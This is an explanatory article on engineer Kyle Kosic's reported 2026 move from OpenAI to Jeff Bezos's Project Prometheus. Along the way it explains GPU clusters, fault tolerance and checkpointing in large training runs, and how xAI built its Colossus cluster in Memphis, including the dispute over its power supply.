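# Kyle Kosic's move to Jeff Bezos's Project Prometheus

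## What was reported in April 2026, and the terms it uses

Kyle Kosic is an American engineer who works on the computing systems behind large AI models. Around 6 April 2026, Cristina Criddle and George Hammond reported in the Financial Times article "Jeff Bezos's new lab hires xAI co-founder from OpenAI" that Kosic had joined Project Prometheus. Bezos, the founder of Amazon, runs this AI company with the scientist and investor Vik Bajaj. Kosic came from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and had co-founded xAI, which Elon Musk started in 2023.

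Other outlets repeated the substance within days. The Decoder's *Bezos' Project Prometheus hires xAI co-founder from OpenAI* has the core of it: Kosic had led the infrastructure behind Colossus, xAI's supercomputer in Memphis, Tennessee, and would go on working on AI infrastructure at Prometheus. (A retelling of the same article, Sherwood News' *Bezos poaches xAI cofounder from OpenAI for his Project Prometheus startup*, has him only working on Colossus, which is a weaker claim.)

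The Financial Times reported that Prometheus is building AI to understand the physical world, for jobs such as engine design. A source close to the company told the newspaper that the aim is a model that understands the laws of physics, according to National Technology News' *Bezos's AI start-up poaches xAI co-founder from OpenAI*. *xAI Co-Founder Joins Secret Jeff Bezos Project. Here's What We Know* (Jeanfrancois, 2026) quotes the Financial Times as saying that the company had also "assembled the largest corpus of data on engineering". Outsiders have no way to check that claim. It also fits a little awkwardly with Prometheus's reported plan to take stakes in companies from aviation to architecture to get their private operating data, since much of the data it wants evidently still belongs to others.

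Last came the staff: hundreds of them, in San Francisco, London and Zurich, though other counts from that spring run lower.

All of this rests on people whom the newspaper did not name. Jeanfrancois calls them "people familiar with the matter". Observer's *Jeff Bezos Is Quietly Building an A.I. Dream Team at Project Prometheus* notes that OpenAI declined to comment on Kosic's departure, and none of the follow-up stories includes confirmation of the hire from Kosic, Bezos or Prometheus. The half a dozen outlets that reported it all cite the Financial Times, so they don't confirm it independently. The hire is still quite believable, since several people at two companies would know of it and a false report would be simple to deny. The flattering details (who led what, whose data is largest) deserve more caution, because a friendly source can exaggerate them with little risk.

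xAI makes the chatbot Grok. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026, at a valuation that The Next Web (2026) put at $250 billion, and has since renamed it, but it was called xAI when Kosic worked there. His LinkedIn page described him as a co-founder as early as 2023, when Fortune (2023) listed the company's senior people. Mathews (2024), in *One of the original employees at Elon Musk's xAI has left*, instead called him a "founding engineer" and counted him among the first 11 employees. Some later articles give the number of co-founders as 11 and others as 12, depending on whether they include Musk.

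OpenAI, in San Francisco, is the older company. Musk also co-founded it, in 2015, and left three years later after a power struggle. In late October 2025, OpenAI reached agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware over its conversion into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, formally controls it, as Fortune (2025) reported. Kosic worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2023 and returned in 2024.

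Prometheus is the newest of the three. The New York Times revealed the company in November 2025, and Nusca (2025) relayed the report to readers of Fortune's technology newsletter in *Jeff Bezos will co-lead a new AI startup*. Co-leading the company was Bezos's first operational job since he stepped down as Amazon's chief executive in 2021. Bajaj had been a researcher at Google X, Google's laboratory for long-shot projects, and had co-founded the life sciences company Verily. The company now goes by Prometheus alone and describes its goal as an "artificial general engineer", an AI that can design physical products across many branches of engineering. By June 2026 it had raised $12 billion at a valuation of $41 billion, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Bezos's Prometheus raises $12B at $41B valuation*.

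### GPUs, training runs, clusters and infrastructure

Most of the technical terms in Kosic's field build on one kind of chip, the GPU, or graphics processing unit. A GPU performs many calculations at the same time, while a CPU, the traditional processor in a laptop, handles far fewer at once. The *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, gives this as the reason GPUs process the large amounts of data in AI so much faster. Chip designers first made GPUs to draw pictures, which involves repeating the same small calculation for millions of pixels. Neural networks similarly multiply very large tables of numbers, and most of the multiplications don't depend on one another's results.

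A neural network is a long list of numbers, called parameters, and training is the search for values that make the network useful. The computer runs a batch of examples through the network and measures how wrong the outputs are. It then works out which small change to each parameter would have reduced the error, makes all those changes and takes the next batch. A training run is this whole process, from the starting numbers to the finished model. Runs for the largest models take weeks or months, and their length has grown about 1.4-fold a year, according to *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing behind AI. On that trend, the longest runs would last a full year by around 2029, with a 90% interval of 2026 to 2036. The institute thinks runs beyond a year are unlikely under current conditions.

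One chip could never do this work in a useful time. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) puts Colossus at 200,000 AI chips in March 2025, with a theoretical peak of 2 × 10²⁰ operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. That is about 10¹⁵, or a million billion, operations per second for each chip. At that rate, one chip would need 200,000 days, or nearly 550 years, to do what all of Colossus could do in a day.

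So engineers split the job. Each GPU takes a share of the examples, a slice of the network, or both. At every step of the run, the GPUs exchange their results so that they all start the next step with the same updated parameters. If the connections are slow, the GPUs sit idle, and a company that has paid for 100,000 of them gets the work of far fewer.

In the sense that matters for Kosic's career, a cluster is a large number of GPUs with a network fast enough for them to work together on one training run. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* uses the word more loosely, for any large collection of such chips on one continuous campus, and reserves "AI supercomputer" for clusters with high-bandwidth links between the chips. Epoch AI notes that some owners build GPU clusters without the networking that the most demanding AI work needs, so a count of chips can overstate what a site can do.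 Pilz and colleagues also require a system to have at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading machine when it starts up. Measured against Colossus as it was in March 2025, that is about 2,000 chips of the same kind.

Rahman reports in *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016* that Google trained one of its networks on 800 GPUs in 2016, and that Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 in 2024. According to Epoch AI, Google and OpenAI have since trained Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 across more than one cluster each. This makes the network problem harder, because the GPUs then have to exchange data between buildings or cities.

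AI infrastructure is the broadest of these terms. It covers the chips, the network, storage for data and saved copies of the model, electricity, cooling, and the software that distributes the work and keeps the system running. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the physical part consists of warehouses of specialized chips that use as much power as small cities, and the largest go from empty land to operation in under two years. Pilz and colleagues estimated Colossus's hardware at $7 billion and its power needs at 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households. That is $35,000 and 1,500 watts per chip. Colossus's main GPU, Nvidia's H100, draws at most about 700 watts on its own, so roughly half of the electricity goes to cooling and the equipment around the GPUs.

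"AI infrastructure" is such a broad term that the Financial Times's description of Kosic's new job leaves his actual work unclear. He could be planning a data center for Prometheus from the ground up. He could equally be renting GPUs from a cloud company and writing the software that keeps a training run going on them, which calls for different colleagues and a very different budget. The Decoder, Observer, Jeanfrancois and Sherwood News all repeat the phrase without specifying which kind of work it means.

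### The date of the move

Kosic had probably left OpenAI months before the April 2026 headlines, which read as though Bezos had just lured him away. The evidence is one sentence in National Technology News, which reported that his LinkedIn page listed him as a "builder" at a stealth startup (a company that keeps its work, and often its name, out of public view) since leaving OpenAI "in November of 2026" [sic].

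The article covers an April 2026 report, so the November 2026 date it gives for Kosic's exit must be wrong. The writer probably meant November 2025, since people often put the current year by habit when writing about the recent past. The year could instead be right and the month wrong, which would put his exit between January and early April 2026, but writing "November" for one of those months would be a stranger mistake.

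One piece of evidence suggests that Kosic did not leave OpenAI in 2025. In February 2026, when two more founders left xAI, PCMag's *Elon Musk's xAI Is Having Trouble Holding on to Cofounders* listed the earlier departures and said that Kosic "serves as a member of technical staff" at OpenAI. If that was accurate, he was still there three months after his supposed exit.

That line probably shouldn't count for much. The article was about who had left xAI, and a reporter could have written the line from old coverage without checking where Kosic worked that week. The February round-ups were imprecise about him in other ways. PCMag and Fortune (2026) dated his exit from xAI to mid-2024, but Mathews, whose story came out in late June, had found on his LinkedIn page that he left in April of that year. Fortune also placed Kosic among five founders who had gone "within the past year alone", although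 he had left in 2024.

Mathews's story also shows that Kosic returned from xAI to OpenAI in the spring of 2024 without any announcement. The news came out about two months later, when a journalist looked at his profile. If he left quietly in November 2025 and newspapers reported it only in April 2026, the delay would be similar but longer, which would be natural if his new employer was trying to avoid attention.

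If 2025 is right, his second period at OpenAI lasted about a year and a half, and he left in the same month that the New York Times made Prometheus public. The profile gives only months, so it doesn't show whether he left before or after the story appeared.

Even with the date corrected, it is unclear when Kosic joined Prometheus. As National Technology News describes it, the LinkedIn entry doesn't name the startup. It is fair to infer from the Financial Times report that the startup was Prometheus, but Kosic could also have spent the winter on another venture and joined Bezos afterwards. On this record, he probably left OpenAI in November 2025 and started at Prometheus sometime between then and the first week of April 2026.

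## Kosic's work up to April 2024: keeping large training runs going

Kosic studied physics and worked in data analysis before moving into the work he is known for, keeping large groups of computers running. IQ.wiki, an online encyclopedia, has the fullest list of dates. It is a weak source, but it agrees with what Kosic has said publicly. According to IQ.wiki, he earned a bachelor's degree in theoretical and mathematical physics from the University of Alabama in Huntsville in 2015 and a master's in computer science from Georgia Tech in 2019. Before finishing the master's, he spent about two and a half years at IntegriChain, first as a data analyst and then as a data scientist, followed by short spells at the bank Wells Fargo and at Lucena Research.

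In April 2019 he joined OnScale, a simulation startup, as "Software Engineer, HPC/SRE", and stayed for two years. HPC, or high-performance computing, means running calculations that are too big for one machine on many machines at once. SRE, or site reliability engineering, means keeping a computing service running, as far as possible by writing software that detects and handles faults automatically. Both kinds of work also appear in later descriptions of what he did.

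### Simulation in the cloud at OnScale

OnScale sold engineering simulation that ran on rented supercomputers. An engineer could use it, for example, to compute how a new ultrasound sensor would vibrate without building one. According to Schnitger Corp's *Ansys to acquire OnScale* (2022), customers signed up, repaired the digital model of their part, and divided it into a mesh of small cells. They then chose a solver, the program that computes the physics across those cells, sent the job to a cluster, and paid for the computing they used.

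OnScale's technology came from PZFlex, a solver developed by the engineering firm Weidlinger and validated through 30 years of work for the US Department of Defense and large companies, according to TTWiiN, the technology accelerator that had OnScale in its portfolio. The owners first expected to profit from ultrasound and piezoelectrics (materials that change shape under a voltage). Ian Campbell, who became chief executive in 2017, saw more value in the cloud, according to ENR's *Cloud Engineering Simulator OnScale Purchased by Ansys*. Ansys, a much larger simulation company, completed its purchase of OnScale on 2 May 2022, a year after Kosic had left.

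Kosic's job at OnScale is the closest link between his early career and Prometheus. OnScale wanted to sell to people who design physical products, the field Prometheus works in, and neither OpenAI nor xAI gave him exposure to such customers. But the job lasted two years and ended in 2021, which limits its significance. His title suggests that he looked after the computers and the software that ran the simulations, which someone can do well without being able to model a turbine blade. He probably learned what engineers want from a simulation service and how their simulations behave on a cluster.

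A machine failure also did less damage to those jobs than to the training runs he worked on later. According to Digital Engineering 24/7, part of OnScale's appeal was that engineers could run massive numbers of simulations. If a machine fails during a thousand separate simulations, the operator reruns the one it was working on and the other 999 continue. A training run is a single large job, so one failed machine can stop all of it.

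### Babysitting at OpenAI

Kosic joined OpenAI in April 2021 under the vague title "member of technical staff". He described some of his work there on 14 July 2023, when Musk introduced xAI's team in a live audio discussion on Twitter. In the machine transcript on Readwise, which spells his name "Kosick", he says he worked on high-performance computing (HPC) problems at OpenAI, specifically on the GPT-4 project. McBride and Metz (2023), in *Elon Musk asks why there's no 'massive evidence of aliens'*, covered the same event and also quote him, so the transcript's attribution to Kosic looks sound.

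OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) technical work and authors* (2023), which gives the credits for the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, lists Kosic as one of nine people under "Training run babysitting". It does not list him under its separate headings for distributed training infrastructure, scaling the cluster or hardware correctness.

Babysitting a run means watching it day and night, restarting it when it stops, and deciding whether a sudden jump in the error is harmless or comes from a bug or a broken chip. A wrong guess can waste days of computation on thousands of GPUs. Despite the job's junior-sounding name, the list also includes Daniel Levy, who led optimization for the project, and Hyeonwoo Noh, who led the pretraining research.

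### xAI's "full-stack reliability engineer"

In May 2023 Kosic left for xAI. His stated reason was competition. "The biggest danger of AI is monopolization by a couple of entities," he told the Twitter audience, and he argued that the capital needed to train large models gives their owners incentives that don't match everyone else's. (Less than a year later he went back to OpenAI, presumably one of the entities he had in mind.)

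He introduced himself that day as a distributed systems engineer. Another team member, Ross, talked about scaling GPU clusters, data centers, fast networks, power and cooling. This must be Ross Nordeen, whom Beltran's *xAI org chart* (2023) lists as a former program manager at Tesla. Kosic mentioned no experience with buildings or power. The contrast suggests his strength was the software that makes a cluster usable, although a two-minute introduction is thin evidence. Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026) says more broadly that Kosic "oversaw infrastructure".

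The best short description of Kosic's job comes from slides that xAI showed investors while raising the $6 billion it announced in May 2024. In the slides, which Mathews obtained, xAI called him a "full-stack reliability engineer and data scientist" focused on automation, scalability and distributed computing. Companies tend to flatter their staff in investor slides, but xAI probably wouldn't have invented such an unglamorous description.

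"Full-stack" here means every layer between the chip and the training program. It helps to have one person who understands them all, because the same symptom can start in different layers. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) covers a month of incidents in large training jobs at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. In 62 of them, a program tried to use memory it wasn't allowed to access. Faulty infrastructure, such as broken GPU memory, caused 21 of these. Mistakes in the researchers' own code caused the other 41, and an engineer who knew only hardware might have removed healthy machines in response.

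### What happens when one GPU fails

Large training runs are usually synchronous, so if one GPU drops out, the exchange of results that ends each step can't finish and the whole run stops. This is a nuisance even at modest sizes. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a training run on 480 GPUs that had hardware trouble almost every week, with each failed GPU forcing a restart of the entire job.

A person or program first has to notice the fault. Crashes are easy to detect. At ByteDance, an error message or another sign in the logs usually reveals one in about 60 seconds, according to Wan and colleagues. Hangs take longer to detect. One GPU stalls in the middle of an exchange, all the others wait, and nothing new appears in the logs until a timer in the communication software runs out, which takes 30 or 60 minutes. *Mycroft* (2025) groups such cases under "gray failures" and also describes GPUs that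 keep working, but slowly. Since every step ends only when the last GPU has finished, one slow GPU can hold back thousands.

The worst fault is silent data corruption, in which a chip returns a wrong number and reports no error. The next exchange spreads the corruption to every other GPU. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at Meta in which 32 neighboring parameters, out of two trillion, jumped by more than ten million. Engineers found the bad machine by working out which server held that part of the model. Corruption and other numerical faults interrupted that training job 37 times. The engineers traced all 37 interruptions to seven machines, but some investigations took days.

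Once the run has stopped, the engineers must find the cause. For a failure with a clear error, this took ByteDance between 2 and 15 minutes. One hang took more than an hour and a half of manual work, and finding one GPU that was corrupting data took over eight hours of stress tests. Meta has automated much of the search. Every 5 to 20 seconds, a program collects a record of the exchanges each GPU has joined, and it uses these records to build a graph of which GPU is waiting for which. The GPU that everything else is waiting for is at the end of the chain. Meta's engineers tested the program by injecting about 1,500 faults, and it identified the right server 97.8% of the time.

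When the exact source of a fault is unclear, ByteDance's system removes the whole group of suspect GPUs and resumes the run. This approach is cruder but probably wise. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU per hour, an hour spent diagnosing the fault while a 100,000-GPU cluster sits idle costs $200,000, while leaving a few dozen healthy GPUs unused for an afternoon costs a few hundred dollars.

Then the run needs replacement machines. The K2 team kept four spare servers in addition to the 60 in use. At Meta, returning all the GPUs to the internal cloud and requesting a new set could take five minutes, so the engineers keep a few spares switched on. ByteDance does the same, and its spares run self-tests before they join, because a faulty replacement would stop the run again.

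Finally, the run restarts from a checkpoint, a saved copy of its state that contains the parameters, the extra numbers the training method keeps for each parameter, and the position in the training data. A checkpoint often takes up terabytes. Before any GPU can use it, the GPUs have to reconnect with one another, which took 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds on 98,000, according to Salpekar and colleagues. The first step after a restart can take several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for a normal step. The run also has to repeat every step it had completed since the last save.

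### The software that trained Grok

xAI described its own answer to all this on 3 November 2023, while Kosic was there. xAI's *Announcing Grok* (2023) presents the company's chatbot and, unusually for a product launch, includes a section on engineering. The section compares training to "a freight train thundering ahead", which a single derailed car drags off the tracks. It lists ways in which GPUs fail: manufacturing defects, loose connections, wrong settings, worn memory chips and the occasional random bit flip. Any one of these is rare on any one GPU, but a big enough run meets them all the time.

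xAI built its system on three pieces of software that anyone can download. Kubernetes, which came out of Google, assigns programs to machines across a cluster and starts them again when they crash. JAX, also from Google, lets a researcher write a model as ordinary-looking mathematics in the language Python and turns it into efficient programs for many GPUs. Rust is a programming language whose compiler rejects many common memory errors before a program ever runs.

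Most AI researchers work in Python, so Rust was the distinctive choice. xAI gave a sensible reason for it. The team was small and repairs would take time away from research, so the company wanted code that would "run for months with minimal supervision". But its claim that Rust prevents most of the bugs typical of distributed systems is too strong. Rust stops two parts of one program from corrupting the same memory, but it can't prevent two servers from having conflicting information about which of them has failed, and conflicts of that kind are much of what makes distributed systems hard.

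The company also wrote that its software immediately identified every type of failure and handled it automatically. This can't be literally true, since Meta and ByteDance, with far larger engineering teams, were still spending hours or days on silent corruption years later. In 2023, xAI could plausibly have had software that automatically handled crashes and other obvious faults, which make up the majority of failures.

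It is also unclear how large a training run the software had handled. xAI wrote in one paragraph of synchronizing "tens of thousands of GPUs for months on end", but two paragraphs later it wrote that its next models "will require" coordinating runs on tens of thousands of chips. Grok had received two months of training at that point. The second passage is more believable, so xAI had probably trained Grok-1, the model behind the chatbot, on a smaller cluster.

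No names appear in the engineering section. Its subject closely matches Kosic's role at xAI as the investor slides described it. He very likely wrote or directed some of this software, but nobody has published who did what. The software may be replaced not long after his departure. In May 2026 Musk posted that a replacement written in C, for 220,000 of Nvidia's newer GPUs, was nearly finished, according to a vendor's blog, Basenor's *SpaceX Builds Custom AI Training Stack for 220,000 GPUs*.

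### How often to save: a worked example

How often to save depends on the mean time between failures, the average time a cluster runs before a fault interrupts it, because saving rarely means repeating more work after each failure and saving often takes time away from training. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days while Meta trained its largest model on 16,384 GPUs. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of these, GPU memory 72 and software bugs 54, according to the breakdown Lockwood reproduces in notes on hardware reliability.

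Fifty-four days are 1,296 hours, so the run had an unexpected interruption about every 3.1 hours. Later papers often give 2.7 or 2.8 hours because they also count 47 planned stops for maintenance and updates. Each GPU, together with its share of the server and network around it, stopped the run about once in 50,000 hours, or nearly six years. The hardware was fairly reliable, but the run used so much of it that interruptions were frequent.

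If each GPU in a bigger cluster fails independently and at the same rate, the time between failures is inversely proportional to the number of GPUs. For 100,000 GPUs, that gives 3.1 hours × 16,384 / 100,000, or about 30 minutes.

Suppose now that a save takes C seconds, that the run saves every T seconds, and that the mean time between failures is M seconds. Saving takes up a share C/T of the time. A failure strikes on average halfway between two saves and so destroys T/2 seconds of work, and this happens once every M seconds, for a loss of T/(2M). The total loss is

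C/T + T/(2M)

Longer intervals shrink the first term and increase the second. The sum is smallest where the two are equal, which gives

T = √(2 × C × M)

This is Young's formula, published in 1974. Engineers have since used it for large scientific computations, including the massively parallel physics simulations in *A Scalable and Extensible Checkpointing Scheme for Massively Parallel Simulations* (2017). *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) explains it by the same balance between time spent saving checkpoints and work lost to failures. At the best interval, the total fraction of time lost is √(2C/M). The results for Meta's cluster and for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs are as follows.

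| GPUs | Time between failures | Time to save | Best interval between saves | Time lost, before restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 30 seconds | 13.6 minutes | 7% |
| 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 5 seconds | 5.6 minutes | 3% |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes | 30 seconds | 5.5 minutes | 18% |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes | 5 seconds | 2.3 minutes | 7% |

On the larger cluster, an 18% loss is equivalent to leaving 18,000 GPUs idle. Cutting the save time from 30 seconds to 5 recovers more than half of this loss and requires only software and storage. A good reliability engineer can be worth about that much computing capacity. The gains are limited because the loss scales with the square root of the save time, so engineers have to make saving four times as fast to halve the loss.

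If failures come every 30 minutes and each restart takes ten minutes, restarts take up another third of the cluster's time. Adding the 18% would bring the total loss to about half, most of which does not depend on how often the cluster saves.

These figures assume that all work stops during a save. On many systems, however, the GPUs can quickly copy their state into nearby memory and resume work while slower hardware moves the copy to permanent storage. *Optimal Checkpointing Period* (2013) treats this case separately. The formula also requires the time between failures to be long compared with the time to save and restart, which is barely true with a half-hour between failures and a ten-minute restart. A researcher named Daly later refined the formula to account for recovery time, as *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013) recounts, but the refined version relies on the same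 kind of approximation.

The proportional scaling is the weakest part of this estimate. *TrainMover* (2024) cites another figure from Meta, a failure every 7.9 hours for jobs on 1,024 GPUs. Scaled the same way, that would mean a failure every half-hour on 16,384 GPUs, but the Llama 3 team had one every three hours. The failure rate per GPU therefore differed about sixfold between two sets of jobs at the same company. The age of the hardware and how carefully engineers treat it evidently matter a lot, so half an hour for 100,000 GPUs is only a rough guess.

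### Failure rates and remedies in 2025 and 2026

Meta has since trained on clusters of about that size. Salpekar and colleagues report that a job on roughly 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. That is about 40% below the rate for the earlier Llama 3 run, which works out to 3.8 if each server held eight GPUs, so the hardware or its upkeep had improved. Faulty GPU processors had been the top cause of interruptions, but after engineers worked on that problem, GPU memory became the top cause.

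The same paper gives a figure of one failure every 18 minutes for 100,000 GPUs, but scaling the rate on 32,000 GPUs in proportion would give one about every 50 minutes. The paper doesn't explain the gap, and it attributes the 18 minutes to an estimate in one passage and to production data in another. The bigger cluster may have been newer and still had early faults, or the longer network between buildings may have caused additional failures.

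The difference matters for the paper's main result. Restarting the whole cluster took ten minutes, even after a lot of work to speed it up. With a failure every 18 minutes, that leaves 8 minutes of training out of every 18, or 44%. The real share would be lower, because the run also has to repeat work from the last checkpoint. If failures came every 50 minutes instead, the old method would already give 80%, which is what the new method achieves in the paper.

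For the new method, Meta's engineers divided 98,000 GPUs into 12 groups of 8,192, each with a complete copy of the model and its own share of the training data. The groups exchange results at the end of each step. When a GPU fails, only its group drops out, and the other 11 keep training at normal speed.

A repaired group can rejoin without making the others pause, as they would have to in an ordinary system. The others have kept training while it was away, so any checkpoint it loads will be out of date by the time it has finished loading. Instead, the returning group copies the latest state directly from the memory of a healthy group during a step, and contributes zeros to the exchange at the end of that step. The zeros don't change the sum, but the returning group receives the total from the others and makes the same update, which brings it level with them.

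By the paper's arithmetic, a repair still takes ten minutes, but the whole run stops for only three of them. For the other seven, it continues at 11/12 of its speed, which raises the useful share of the time to 80%. (The paper's formula has 11/18, evidently a misprint, because only 11/12 gives 80%.) The three-minute figure is somewhat optimistic, because it depends on two fixes that the engineers made after the test. In the test, a failure stopped the run for about three minutes, and the group's return added another 100 seconds. Without the fixes, the same arithmetic gives about 72%, which is still far better than 44%.

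One of those fixes shows that this work can extend to managing electrical power. When 98,000 GPUs stop at once, their power draw drops sharply, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* had already described swings of tens of megawatts that strained the electricity grid. So Meta had installed a mechanism to smooth out sudden changes in power use. In the test, the failure triggered this mechanism, which delayed recovery by 45 seconds.

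ByteDance focused on reducing the time spent saving. Its system keeps backup copies of the training state on other machines in the cluster, chosen so that a single fault is unlikely to destroy both a machine's state and its backup. After a failure, the system doesn't have to fetch terabytes from slow remote storage. According to Wan and colleagues, it can save at every step while slowing training by less than 0.9%. This nearly eliminates the trade-off in Young's formula, because a failure destroys only about one step of work. A three-month training job on 9,600 GPUs spent up to 97% of its time on useful training.

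That result is for a cluster a tenth the size of Meta's, so the two percentages aren't comparable. Meta's own job on 32,000 GPUs reached 95% to 97% with ordinary restarts. Somewhere between 32,000 and 100,000 GPUs, ordinary restarts stop being good enough, and engineers need something like Meta's groups.

ByteDance's records also show that broken hardware is only one cause of interruptions. Over three months, across all the language-model training on its platform, the company logged more than 38,000 failures with a clear error and nearly 6,000 without one. In another 9,582 incidents, 17% of the total, people stopped a run on purpose, mostly to change the code or the data. Researchers keep improving a model's code while it trains, and each new version can introduce faults. ByteDance's system therefore holds back changes that aren't urgent until the next failure, when the run has to restart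 anyway.

Engineers can do some of this work before the GPUs arrive. Meta's team built a simulated cluster out of ordinary processors, which are much easier to get, and ran the coordinating software on it as if it had 100,000 GPUs. At that size, the groups took nine seconds to agree on which of them were healthy. The team cut this to 0.7 seconds and later measured the same time on the real cluster.

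The effect on the finished model is less certain. Meta's engineers found that dropping and re-adding groups made no lasting difference to model quality, but they tested this with small models on 256 GPUs. They ran the system at full size once, briefly, and plan to repeat the test when 100,000 GPUs are free again.

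## Building Colossus in 2024, and Kosic's part in it

In 2024 xAI built Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs in Memphis. Hetzner (2024) reported in *Elon Musk’s just fired up Colossus* that xAI had trained Grok-2, the model it released that August, on only about 15,000 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs.

Builders had told Musk that a data center of this size would take 18 to 24 months, which he thought would make losing to competitors "a certainty". In NewsNation's *Elon Musk finally reveals ‘why Memphis’ for xAI supercomputer*, he explained that xAI therefore looked for a vacant factory in good condition. It found one that the appliance maker Electrolux had left. The building was ready immediately, but its electricity supply was far too small, which caused most of the later problems.

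### Servers, racks and halls

*Inside the 100K GPU xAI Colossus Cluster that Supermicro Helped Build* (Kennedy, 2024) is the most detailed public description of Colossus. Supermicro, which made many of the servers, paid for the tour, and Kennedy blurred or kept vague some details that xAI considered sensitive. The article is a good source for the cluster's layout but a weaker one for how well it works.

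Each server holds eight H100s. Eight servers make a rack of 64 GPUs, and eight racks with their network equipment make a group of 512. The GPUs fill four halls of about 25,000 each, for a total of 12,500 servers in roughly 1,560 racks. Dell supplied about half of the racks, but Kennedy describes only Supermicro's.

The grouping affects how engineers write training software. The eight GPUs in a server have much faster connections to one another than to the rest of the cluster, so engineers put the parts of a model that exchange the most data in the same server. Data that crosses between halls travels furthest and is most likely to meet congestion.

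Supermicro also designed the servers for quick repair. Technicians can disconnect the cooling hoses by hand and slide out a tray of parts without taking the server out of the rack. This saves a lot of labor in a cluster this big, where GPUs fail often.

Storage sits in separate servers that use flash memory instead of spinning disks, because flash is faster and takes less power and space, though it can cost more for the same capacity. The GPUs write their checkpoints to these servers. Other racks hold ordinary CPU servers, which prepare data and do other jobs that would waste a GPU.

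### The network

Each of the eight GPUs in a Colossus server has its own network card with a connection of 400 gigabits per second, 400 times as fast as a common office connection. A ninth connection, on a separate network, serves the server's CPUs. The nine connections give each server a total of 3.6 terabits per second.

NVIDIA (2024) describes the GPU network as having three tiers of switches, and simple arithmetic shows why two would not do. A switch of the type xAI chose can serve 128 connections at 400 gigabits. Suppose each switch in the bottom tier uses 64 of these for GPUs and 64 for the tier above, so that all the GPUs can send at full speed at once. Two tiers can then connect at most 128²/2 = 8,192 GPUs, which isn't enough for even one of the four halls. Three tiers can connect up to 128³/4, or about 524,000. (xAI's actual wiring may differ from this textbook design.)

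A network like this has many routes between two distant GPUs. Ordinary Ethernet, the technology behind most office networks, uses a fixed rule to assign each stream of data to a single route. This works well with millions of small streams, because they spread out evenly. A training run instead produces a few enormous streams at the same moment. When two of them land on the same cable, each gets half the speed while other cables carry nothing.

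Nvidia's version of Ethernet, Spectrum-X, lets switches send each piece of a stream along the least busy route. The receiving card puts the pieces in the right place in memory, and the sending cards slow down when congestion builds. According to Nvidia, Colossus maintained 95% data throughput while training Grok, whereas standard Ethernet at that scale would deliver 60%.

Suppose each training step takes 8 seconds of calculation and then 2 seconds of exchanging results at 95% throughput. At 60% throughput, the exchange would take about 3.2 seconds (2 × 95/60), and the step would last 11.2 seconds instead of 10. The cluster would do about 10% less work in the same time, as if 10,000 GPUs were missing. Engineers can avoid part of this loss by starting the exchange while the calculation is still running, so the real difference could be smaller.

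The 95% throughput figure comes from NVIDIA, which sells the network and doesn't say how many GPUs were in the job it measured. Plain Ethernet is also an easy comparison. Large clusters had usually used InfiniBand, a specialized technology that NVIDIA also sells, and the announcement gives no throughput figure for it. Kennedy called xAI's use of Ethernet at this size "a really bold move".

### Cooling

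At full power, the GPUs in one rack give off about 45 kilowatts of heat, as much as 30 household space heaters. Air alone can't easily remove that much heat from such a small space. In Colossus, a pump unit at the bottom of each rack pushes coolant through metal blocks on the hottest chips. The warm coolant returns to the unit, which passes the heat to water in the building's pipes. That water flows to chillers outside and comes back cool. Each unit has spare pumps and power supplies, so technicians can replace a broken pump or power supply without shutting down the rack's 64 GPUs.

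Memory, network cards and power supplies still need fans. The fans blow warm air out of the back of the rack through a door filled with liquid that carries off the heat. The air returns to the hall about as cool as it entered the rack, so xAI did not have to install huge air conditioners.

Officials at the city's utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water, estimated that the site would need up to a million gallons of water a day, according to Hetzner. In February 2025 the city council agreed to sell xAI 13 acres for an $80 million plant to recycle wastewater for cooling.

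### Eight megawatts

The factory's grid connection could deliver only 8 megawatts at first, enough to run about 5,300 GPUs at 1,500 watts each, including cooling and other equipment. xAI was installing 100,000 GPUs, which needed about 150 megawatts.

xAI made up the difference with generators that burned natural gas. NPR (2024) reported more than a dozen of them on the site by September 2024. Aerial photographs from April 2025 showed 35 turbines with a combined capacity of 422 megawatts, by which time the cluster had doubled in size.

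The Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal body that generates the region's electricity, approved more than 100 megawatts for the site in November 2024. Mathews (2025) found in *Memphis warns it may not be able to power Elon Musk’s lofty* that the utility was still working on xAI's first requests when the company announced a rapid expansion. xAI didn't connect to a new substation supplying 150 megawatts until 1 May 2025, according to the Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025). So the cluster relied mainly on gas for its first nine months.

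In a synchronous training run, the power draw of all the GPUs jumps and drops together within milliseconds, faster than generators can follow. xAI's engineers put Megapacks, Tesla's container-sized batteries, between the power source and the servers to smooth out these swings, and Kennedy reported that this made the installation more reliable. By May 2025 the site had 150 megawatts of these batteries, which could also carry it through short outages.

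### The dispute over the turbines

Community leaders and city council members in Memphis told NPR that they learned of the project the night before its announcement in June 2024 or on the day itself. At the press conference, Ted Townsend, who heads the Greater Memphis Chamber, a business association, would not give the location, citing "global security concerns".

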